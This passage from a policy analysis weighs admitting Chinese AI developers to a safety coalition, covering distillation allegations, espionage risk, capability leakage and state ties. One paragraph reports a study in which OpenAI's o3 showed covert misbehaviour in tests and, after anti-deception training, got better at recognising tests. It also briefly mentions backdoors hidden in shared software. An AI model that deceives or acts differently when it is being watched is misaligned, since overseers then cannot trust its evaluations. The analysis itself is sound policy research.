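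Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, partly because account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and because other companies had sometimes seen the same activity.

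In an April 23 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to PC Gamer. The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. TechRadar says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The next accusation was against Alibaba. In a June letter, Anthropic told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (Avcioglu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies judged that the Chinese government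 was probably aware of the activity (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collected the figures for five of them. The table adds an average daily rate because Anthropic counted over periods of very different lengths.

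| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

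DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. The short periods may have been unusually busy, so the rates do not show what each company did over a whole year. The figures also count requests and do not measure how much a model improved as a result. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the American agencies' claim that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, but the published counts cannot confirm it.

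Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. The requests included names, company data and working passwords. If this is true, it matters for membership as much as the distillation does, because a company that treats its customers' confidential data this way would be a poor choice to hold a coalition's incident reports.

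### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's embassy in Washington called the White House accusation "pure slander" and said Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

The companies have said less. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder that Chinese companies were climbing.

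Anthropic objects to the lack of permission and the fraudulent accounts, not to distillation itself, and Tian's defence does not address the accounts. Critics also point out that American developers have used other people's work without permission. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case (Fortune, 2026), and music publishers are suing it over song lyrics. These cases make Anthropic's complaint look selective, but they are not evidence about whether the Chinese companies did what it alleges.

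Anthropic also has something to gain. The February announcement doubled as an argument for restricting chip exports to China, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai. The distillation claims rest on the accusers' own records and the judgement of American agencies, and have not been tested in a trial like Ding's, in which half the counts failed. Still, two competing companies and three agencies have made similar accusations, so the general claim is credible even if some of the details are wrong.

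The accusations have so far had few consequences for the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were possible, but by November US officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. Uren (2026) had predicted in May, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, that the government's plans would not worry Chinese laboratories much.

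### The Forum's arrangement against distillation

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. They planned to detect such attempts together and report them publicly, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Each company sees only the requests that reach its own models. If Google and OpenAI share what they see, they may recognise a campaign that looks like ordinary use to each of them alone.

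Antitrust law limits what AI companies can exchange. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law unless the information could reveal business details or prices. Evidence of distillation can include a lot of customer data, so the companies are cautious about sharing it. The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing AI threat information in July 2025, but by February 2026 there was no timetable for creating it. Anthropic's June letter asked Congress to make sharing between American laboratories easier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

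The Forum probably could not admit the accused companies to this exchange. If DeepSeek took part, the other members could not discuss accounts they suspected of belonging to DeepSeek without warning it. Excluding DeepSeek does little harm to safety, because the exchange exists to protect the members from companies like DeepSeek, which would have little reason to help.

The conflict affects the rest of the Forum less directly. The announcement named only three of the Forum's six members, so the Forum can already run an exchange without every member. It could keep a Chinese member out of this one. But employees who believe Zhipu is copying their models will probably be guarded with its representatives on any subject.

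It would be difficult to avoid this problem by choosing a different company, because the September advisory names all four developers whose open-weight models matter most (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu) and two of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments (Zhipu and MiniMax). The Forum could require applicants to end unauthorized distillation as a condition of admission. American developers could check compliance in their own records, but they would miss any activity they could not trace.

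### What a seat would reveal

Members of a coalition learn things about each other that are not in published reports. Much of this is unnecessary for the coalition's work.

| Information | How a thief could use it | What outsiders can already find | What the coalition needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and roles of staff | To choose whom to recruit or deceive | Many names, from research papers and professional profiles | A contact point at each company |
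| Security practices | To look for the weakest defence | General guidance | Confirmation from an auditor that defences meet a standard |
| Test results | To learn what a competitor's model can do | Selected results, usually at release | Scores and methods, without the material that drew out a dangerous ability |
| Unreleased plans | To decide what to steal, and when | Little | Usually nothing |

Names are the hardest of these to withhold. A company can give the coalition a shared email address, but engineers discussing an urgent problem need to know whom they are talking to. Over a few years of meetings, a Chinese representative would also learn who handles security at each company. The same meetings would reveal who has access to new models and perhaps who is unhappy at work, which public profiles rarely show.

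Security practices are easier to protect. Members need to know that a competitor guards its weights well, because anyone who stole them could use the model without its safeguards. They don't need to know how the competitor does so. An auditor could inspect each company and report only whether it met an agreed standard.

A coalition exists mainly to compare test results, so it cannot withhold them entirely. A competitor would learn roughly how far ahead a developer was from a report that its unreleased model can carry out most of a simulated network attack. Members could delay such reports until the model's release, or send them to a government tester instead, but a late report gives other developers less time to prepare. A coalition could also give some members less detail than others, as Microsoft did in its vulnerability programme. Results shared on purpose might help a competitor build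 better models, but that is a separate problem from theft.

A coalition needs to know its members' plans for unreleased models mainly if they have promised to slow down, because someone then has to check when training starts and stops. Outside evaluators could do this without showing the schedule to competitors. For ordinary safety work, antitrust law is already a good reason for companies not to discuss their plans.

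A Chinese member would reveal the same kinds of information to American companies. Beijing might object to a Chinese developer joining for that reason, as it has discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Even a Chinese company that wanted to keep a coalition's secrets might not be able to. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret anything they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to seek "necessary" help from organisations and citizens, using a Chinese verb that can mean either "request" or "require". Under Article 28, a person who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct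 is criminal.

Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. In 2018, Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that the law does not empower the state to make a company plant spying tools in its equipment. On this reading, the words "in accordance with the law" limit the duties, as does Article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

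Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, rejected the opinion in 2019. He argued that the wording matters much less than whether anybody can hold the party and the state to it, and a Chinese company that refused could not count on a court to protect it. American intelligence agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but those companies can challenge an order before a judge, even if the proceedings are secret.

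Clarke's argument is more persuasive on the point that matters to a coalition. It also implies that the 2017 law changed less than people often assume, because the state could pressure companies before the law existed and could still do so if China repealed it. There is no well-known case of an agency using the law to obtain a foreign partner's secrets from an AI developer, but the duty of secrecy makes it unlikely that such a case would become public.

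The Chinese state's power to compel a company is not evidence that it has used that power. The American agencies alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation, and Ding's judge did not accept that a plan to do business in China proved an intent to help its government. A coalition can decide what to send a Chinese member by assuming that the Chinese state could read it, without having to establish whether the state has compelled each company. For software flaws, the 48-hour reporting rule makes such access close to certain.

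### Theft without membership and theft through contact

People who favour admitting Chinese developers can argue that theft happens anyway, and their opponents can answer that regular contact would make it easier. Both can be right, as a simple calculation shows.

Let p be the chance that a rival obtains a certain secret from outside, and c the chance that joint work gives it away. If contact does not help the rival in any other way, then:

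added exposure = (1 − p) × c

If contact also helps the rival recruit insiders or plan intrusions, the chance of obtaining the secret by those routes rises from p to a higher value, p′. Then:

added exposure = (1 − p) − (1 − p′)(1 − c)

The percentages below are invented to show how this works.

| Secret | p | p′ | c | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance that the coalition has published | 100% | 100% | 10% | None |
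| A test result that members circulate | 40% | 40% | 10% | 6 percentage points |
| The same result, if contact also helps recruiters | 40% | 45% | 10% | 10.5 percentage points |
| Model weights that no member circulates | 5% | 7% | 0% | 2 percentage points |

The argument that theft happens anyway assumes that secrets are likely to be stolen even without Chinese membership in the Forum. The Ding case and the distillation figures support this for some kinds of knowledge, since the Forum had no Chinese members at the time. But they cannot show that contact adds no risk. They are also weak evidence about the best-guarded secrets, which are less likely to be stolen anyway, so membership puts more at risk. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use, so a leak about such a model could give a rival something it was not already getting.

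Better defences would also weaken the argument. In October, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This is the company's own early result, but if it holds up, Chinese developers will have more to gain from other sources, including a coalition.

The last row of the table is the most troubling for supporters of membership. No member shares its model weights with the coalition, yet membership raises the risk that they will be stolen, because contact helps the rival find the right person to recruit or deceive. Careful rules about documents would not remove this risk. A two-point rise in the chance of losing a model's weights could easily matter more than a ten-point rise in the chance of losing a test result.

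There is good evidence that Chinese intelligence has used professional contact in this way, though it comes from aviation rather than AI. In 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. There he met Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security using a false identity, who later asked him for technical information about the company's work. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021 of conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

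The same case shows that a recruiter needs only an invitation to a talk, and AI researchers already receive many of them. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that 41% of its 2025 sample worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes. Researchers from the two countries also write many papers together. For a scientist who already attends such conferences, a few more meetings each year would add little exposure.

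Membership would add more to the risk of espionage for people who rarely meet Chinese colleagues, such as the engineers who protect a company's weights. Nobody has measured the added risk, because no coalition of this kind has had Chinese members. The nearest comparison is Microsoft's programme, where a leak was suspected but never proved. Companies could lower the risk by sending representatives who work on evaluations or policy and have no access to weights or training code. A recruiter who won over one of these representatives would still need that person's help to reach a colleague with better access.

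## Safety research that also raises capability

A Chinese member could follow every rule and still learn things that improve its models. This is capability leakage, a gain in a rival's AI capability that comes from knowledge shared for safety purposes. Better security doesn't prevent it, because members share the knowledge voluntarily.

Sharing such research can do harm in two ways. Suppose American developers are four months ahead, and a safety technique saves a month of work for each developer that adopts it. If the technique is new to everyone, the lead stays at four months, but both sides reach every dangerous level of capability a month sooner. If the Americans already use it and share it with a Chinese member, only that member speeds up, and the lead falls to three months. People who fear that AI is advancing too fast will worry more about the first case, and people who fear losing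 to China will worry more about the second.

### How human feedback made models more useful

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only to predict text often fails to do what a user asks. To fix this, people compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers worked on RLHF as an early step towards making AI systems do what people want.

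Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also made the models better products. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred the RLHF-trained one about 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) presented similar work as evidence that developers can make AI safer and more useful at once. This gives companies a reason to adopt safety methods, but it also means that a coalition could not share such a method with a rival without making the rival's models more useful.

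These tests measured which answers people liked, not whether a model can solve harder problems. Much of the benefit of RLHF came from making the model's existing abilities easier to use.

People disagree about how much this sped up AI development. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in an online debate, *thoughts on the impact of rlhf research*. He argued that RLHF had little effect on revenue at the time, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway. A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra AI investment.

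Christiano found that figure reasonable once he learned that the critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to 16. Both estimates are rough and cover the whole product, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. They also concern the speed of the entire field, so they aren't evidence that any rival caught up. Few findings from a safety coalition would have nearly as much commercial impact as RLHF, so a typical finding should have a far smaller effect.

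Anthropic's researchers warned that people could also use RLHF for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They added that someone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the goal and train it to be harmful.

Other safety work may overlap with capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capability and the computing power used to train them. Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. The link was strong for truthfulness and alignment and weaker for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy). On measures of weapons risk, more capable models tended to do worse.

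A bigger model may score better on both kinds of test, so this doesn't prove that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. But it does mean a coalition could share a technique because it raised a safety score, when the technique had mostly made the model more capable.

### Tests that show how to obtain a capability

The methods a thorough tester uses to bring out a dangerous ability may also work for a developer who wants that ability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models.

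A test that measures a capability well can also help a developer improve it. For example, a simulated network that awards a point for each completed step of an attack can measure a model's hacking ability, but a developer could also use the points as a reward in training. The details that laboratories need to compare results, such as prompts and tools, could often help a rival too. Members could withhold these and share only the scores, but other laboratories would then struggle to repeat the test.

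### Four risks in four kinds of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint work could advance the world's most capable models or help the rival catch up. It could expose sensitive information unrelated to AI, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way around a system's protections) in shared software.

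They consider these risks in four areas. Verification covers ways to confirm claims about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures, including safety frameworks. Infrastructure means shared software and computers. Evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
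|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and rarely improves it | Minimal: partners can limit checks to properties that all of them already know | Minimal to moderate: hardware checks may reveal chip designs, though some methods avoid this | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor to fake compliance, but open development and rewards for finding flaws reduce the danger |
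| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what all of them know | Minimal: most draw on widely known facts, and partners can avoid secret subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though countries have used standards for their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can help capability research but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools too, though partners may notice if it does so on a shared system | Moderate: building on existing systems may mean revealing how they work | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with shared software |
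| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: ways of drawing out abilities add little compared with direct work on capability | Minimal to moderate: the rival may learn those methods | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests can require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: sharing a benchmark is fairly safe, but joint testing may give a partner access to a model |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation between rivals better than infrastructure and evaluations do, though they don't advise against work on the other two. They add that politics could damage work on protocols. World Trade Organization rules favour international standards over national ones, which they say has helped China hold foreign companies to telecommunications standards that Chinese participants had largely pushed through. They regard such cases as exceptions.

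The ratings are the researchers' judgements, supported by examples rather than measurements. Each rating also averages over very different activities. For example, shared tests for biased answers and for weapons knowledge are both evaluations, but only the weapons tests are likely to involve national secrets.

The paper did not investigate benefits, which is a bigger limitation for a coalition. Protocols look safe to share largely because they contain little that is new, so a Chinese developer may also learn little from them. A coalition that shared only what scored "minimal" could be sharing mostly what its rivals could already read. Cooperating on verification would be more useful than sharing protocols if governments want to agree on limits, because both sides would need to trust the method. But while Washington refuses to slow down, there is no such limit to verify.

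### Six things a coalition might share

The next table assesses six items against the same four risks, ordered roughly from safest to most dangerous. The first four belong to areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated. Their analysis doesn't cover training methods, and biological test results are more sensitive than most evaluations, so the last two judgements go beyond theirs.

| Item | Could it raise a rival's capability? | Other risks | What members could share with a Chinese developer |
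|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI incident | No | A government might want wording that leaves out its own failures | All of it |
| Template for a safety framework | Hardly | Disputes over political wording | All of it |
| Method for verifying compute use | Hardly | Could reveal chip designs or a data centre's security; a partner could plant a backdoor | The method, developed in public, without details of particular sites |
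| Evaluation toolkit | A little, because the tools also help with ordinary development | Tampering with shared code | The general software, without the prompts and tools that best draw out dangerous abilities |
| Training method that reduces deception | Yes, because dependable agents are more useful | Someone might reverse it to train a deceptive model | The method, if it makes models much safer |
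| Biological-risk test results | A little, through the methods behind them | Questions and answers could help someone make a weapon | A broad finding, without questions or answers |

The new channel between Washington and Beijing has no published definition of an incident, so a shared one would be useful. Bucknall and colleagues note that it would also let countries compare their records. Agreeing on a definition is safe because it doesn't oblige anyone to reveal a particular incident.

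AISI has already published its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, which runs tests and records the results, so a Chinese engineer can download it today. The international network used Inspect in a 2024 trial alongside Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Excluding Alibaba from a group that maintains such software keeps almost nothing from Alibaba. A private collection of cyber tests that runs on the same software is much more sensitive, so the effect of exclusion can depend heavily on whether members share only the software or also the tests.

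Training against deception is the hardest item to classify. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a method that teaches a model to reason about rules against deception before it acts. The method reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of tests to 0.4%. The trained models also became better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

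A Chinese developer that adopted a better version of this training would have a more attractive product, because customers want an agent that admits when it has failed. Everyone else would face fewer deceptive agents. As with resistance to hijacking, most users would want to keep this training after the weights are public. The case for sharing is therefore strong unless the method greatly increases what an agent can do, which members could check by testing the same model with and without it.

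For biological risks, publishing even a score alone can be dangerous. An attacker who reads that one open-weight model is far better than the others at virology knows which one to download. Members could instead send that finding privately to the developer and governments. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private. With such a system, Zhipu might learn how its next model scored without seeing the questions, and the testers might not need a copy of its weights. Zhipu would still have to trust that the test was fair.

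### How much is already public

Sharing adds to leakage only when the Chinese developer would not have learned the same thing anyway. Much safety research is public. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted roughly 30,000 safety-related papers published between 2017 and 2022, about 2% of all AI research. It is unknown what share of all safety research these papers represent, because companies don't report how much they leave unpublished.

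Joint papers spread knowledge too. Pairs of American and Chinese researchers accounted for about 12.4% of international collaboration in AI between 2020 and 2024, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). They were the most common pairing in four of the study's five subfields. The exception was machine learning, the subfield closest to much of today's work on language models. These figures cover AI research in general. In Bucknall and colleagues' count of safety papers, Americans' most common foreign co-authors were Chinese. That count leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it covers little of the period since ChatGPT made the field more commercial.

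Knowledge has also moved from China to the United States. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less computation and that Western researchers widely adopted.

American companies have become more secretive about capability. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety as reasons. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI research papers by six months.

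These companies mainly withhold how they build better models, which a safety coalition rarely needs to know. Many Chinese developers, by contrast, publish their weights, and often their training methods, but few safety results. An exchange limited to safety could therefore give American members information they can't get now. However, as companies publish less, it becomes harder to argue that a Chinese member would learn only what was already public.

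Often the coalition would only be sharing early what its members already planned to publish. Suppose a method is worth two weeks of progress and its developer plans to publish it in six months. If members give it to a Chinese developer now, a four-month lead shrinks to about three and a half months immediately instead of in six months. If the method's developer never planned to publish it, the loss lasts until the Chinese developer finds the method independently. Before sharing a result, members could therefore ask its developer when it expected to publish.

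### The weapon locks that Washington explained to Moscow

The United States has knowingly given safety technology to a rival before. In the early 1960s, it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that lock a nuclear weapon so that nobody can detonate it without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

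A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, though it might, at most, make a government more willing to spread its weapons among distant bases. RLHF, by contrast, improved the AI product itself, and a method that produces more honest agents might do the same. The lock precedent is therefore a good argument for sharing a way to verify compute use or define an incident, but a weaker one for sharing training methods.

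The Soviet government kept control of its weapons after locking them, whereas a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model. Better safeguards would be more useful for models that Chinese companies keep on their own servers than for models whose weights they publish.

Complex safety technology is also harder to share. American engineers built later locks more deeply into the weapons, which made them harder to explain safely. In the 1990s, the United States reportedly declined to help China with similar technology, partly because officials feared revealing too much about American warheads. Many AI safety methods are closer to the later locks because using them well depends on data, software and experience that a short description leaves out.

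Washington explained its early locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviets without letting their engineers into its weapons laboratories. A coalition could likewise publish a safety method, or send it to Alibaba and DeepSeek, without admitting either company. Membership would help most with methods that people can learn only by working with the engineers who developed them.

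## Legitimacy for firms with state ties

Membership in a safety coalition would give a Chinese developer a credential as well as information. Alibaba can learn a published safety method without joining, but it cannot tell customers that it belongs to the same coalition as Google and OpenAI. Opponents of inclusion worry about giving that credential to a state-linked firm, meaning one that a government partly owns, directs, hires for military or security work, or can compel to help it. The credential could win such a firm more customers than its safeguards justify and make governments slower to restrict it.

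### How a credential could turn into sales

Suppose managers at an Indonesian hospital are considering a Chinese model that they cannot test themselves. They buy it because its developer belongs to a well-known safety coalition. The developer then has more foreign customers, who would object if their governments tried to ban it. Each step depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Step | What it assumes | Reason for doubt |
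|---|---|---|
| Membership reassures customers | They know the coalition but don't check what it requires | Companies such as Airbnb already use Chinese models without this reassurance |
| Procurement offices accept it | They are free to take it into account | US civilian agencies may not buy DeepSeek's products, whatever its credentials |
| Sales rise | Doubts about safety were costing the developer business | Qwen already leads the world in downloads |
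| Restrictions become harder to justify | Governments restrict the developer because its models seem unsafe | US officials mostly cite military ties and access to data |

Official labels can change how others treat a company. After the Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, Washington's leading lobbying firms rushed to drop Alibaba as a client, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*. But the law gave them a strong reason, because the Pentagon could no longer do business with companies that shared a lobbyist with a listed firm. A voluntary coalition's approval has no comparable legal effect.

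Zhipu's experience more directly tests whether a safety credential protects a developer from restrictions. It signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and eight months later the US government put it on the Entity List, where it remains. Zhipu responded that it had always promoted AI development with the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*.

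The committee that maintains the list is made up of representatives from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. It adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a company using a safety credential to seek removal would have to persuade every department.

The credential would probably matter more outside the United States, where American lists don't bind most buyers. It could also matter more to banks, hospitals and governments, which have to justify their purchases, than to programmers who can download Qwen and try it.

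### Ownership, party committees and censorship

State ties differ in what they let a government do. Ownership can give it a say in management. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund linked to China's internet regulator had bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Chinese officials have used stakes this small in other companies to get board seats. In March 2025, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) from investors including funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Neither investment shows that officials decide how Alibaba or Zhipu tests its models.

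Party committees are so common that they do little to distinguish one Chinese developer from another. The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company with at least three party members, and large private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have party committees. A committee gives the party a presence inside the company, but outsiders usually cannot see its influence over a particular release.

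Censorship is the best-documented tie because the law requiring it is published and testers can observe its effects. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Such censorship is a good reason not to present a coalition's approval as a judgement on a model's political reliability, but it is not evidence that the developer works for the army.

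### What the US government alleges about each company

The Commerce Department added ten Zhipu entities to its Entity List in January 2025. The reason it gave in the Federal Register (2025) was that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no contract, customer or military unit. To list a company, the department needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The department may therefore have unpublished evidence, but it did not need to prove that Zhipu had sold anything to the army.

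Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with its addition to the US entity list, according to the news agency Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity* (2025). In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex said the company's closeness to the Chinese government had both benefits and drawbacks, and expected the listing to damage business confidence and cooperation abroad.

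Congress requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States, including companies that contribute to China's defence industry without belonging to the army. The June 2026 update expanded the list from roughly 130 entities to 188, according to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. The Pentagon can no longer contract directly with listed companies, and from 2027 it cannot buy their products through third parties.

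The Pentagon has published only brief grounds for listing firms as Chinese military companies. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) bases Alibaba's listing on an indirect affiliation with SASAC, the agency that oversees state-owned companies, and an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It gives the same grounds for Baidu and SenseTime. For Tencent, it cites an indirect affiliation with the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Pentagon listed Geosun, which makes laser surveying equipment, partly because the company had received a military production licence. Somebody could check whether a company had received a licence, but the notice doesn't explain what Alibaba's affiliation with the ministry consists of. The ministry oversees China's technology industry, so almost any large technology company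 would have dealings with it.

| Company | US measure | Published ground | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | Its AI research advances military modernisation | It "strongly disagrees" |
| Tencent | Pentagon list, January 2025 | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | It would ask the Pentagon to correct the listing |
| Alibaba | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Affiliation with SASAC and the ministry | It is not a military company, and it has sued |
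| Baidu | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Affiliation with SASAC and the ministry | The suggestion is "entirely baseless" |
| DeepSeek | Ban from civilian agencies' systems, announced October 2026 | Sensitive data could reach China | No immediate comment |

Alibaba said its products serve retail, logistics and business technology and called its 1260H listing "arbitrary and capricious", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). On October 26, a federal judge in California blocked the lobbying rule for Alibaba. The court wanted to see the Pentagon's evidence before deciding whether Alibaba belonged on the list, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*.

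As of late November, Alibaba was still on the Pentagon's list, and the Commerce Department had just added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, to the Entity List. Commerce officials saw a significant risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The Commerce Department's rule gave no details of any violation by Apex.

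The most serious public allegation concerns DeepSeek. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official also said DeepSeek had served PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

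Even accurate records might not prove that DeepSeek had a contract, because a supplier that mentioned DeepSeek may only have downloaded the company's free weights. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely built intelligence tools with proprietary and open-source models, including models from foreign companies. In 2024, researchers linked to the PLA described a military tool they had built on Meta's Llama, which Meta's terms did not allow. The official said that DeepSeek's help went beyond open access to its models, but did not publish a contract that others could examine.

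The Department of Homeland Security's later ban relies mainly on what China could do. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports the department's concern that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could gain access to its infrastructure and to sensitive American data. The risk of access is an inference from DeepSeek's location and from Chinese law, including the intelligence law that obliges companies to cooperate. This is a reasonable argument against sending government data to DeepSeek's own service, but a weaker one against using a copy of DeepSeek's weights that an American company runs on its own servers. The ban also covers third-party services developed with the model.

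DeepSeek did not immediately comment on the ban. China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and urged Washington to use the new AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

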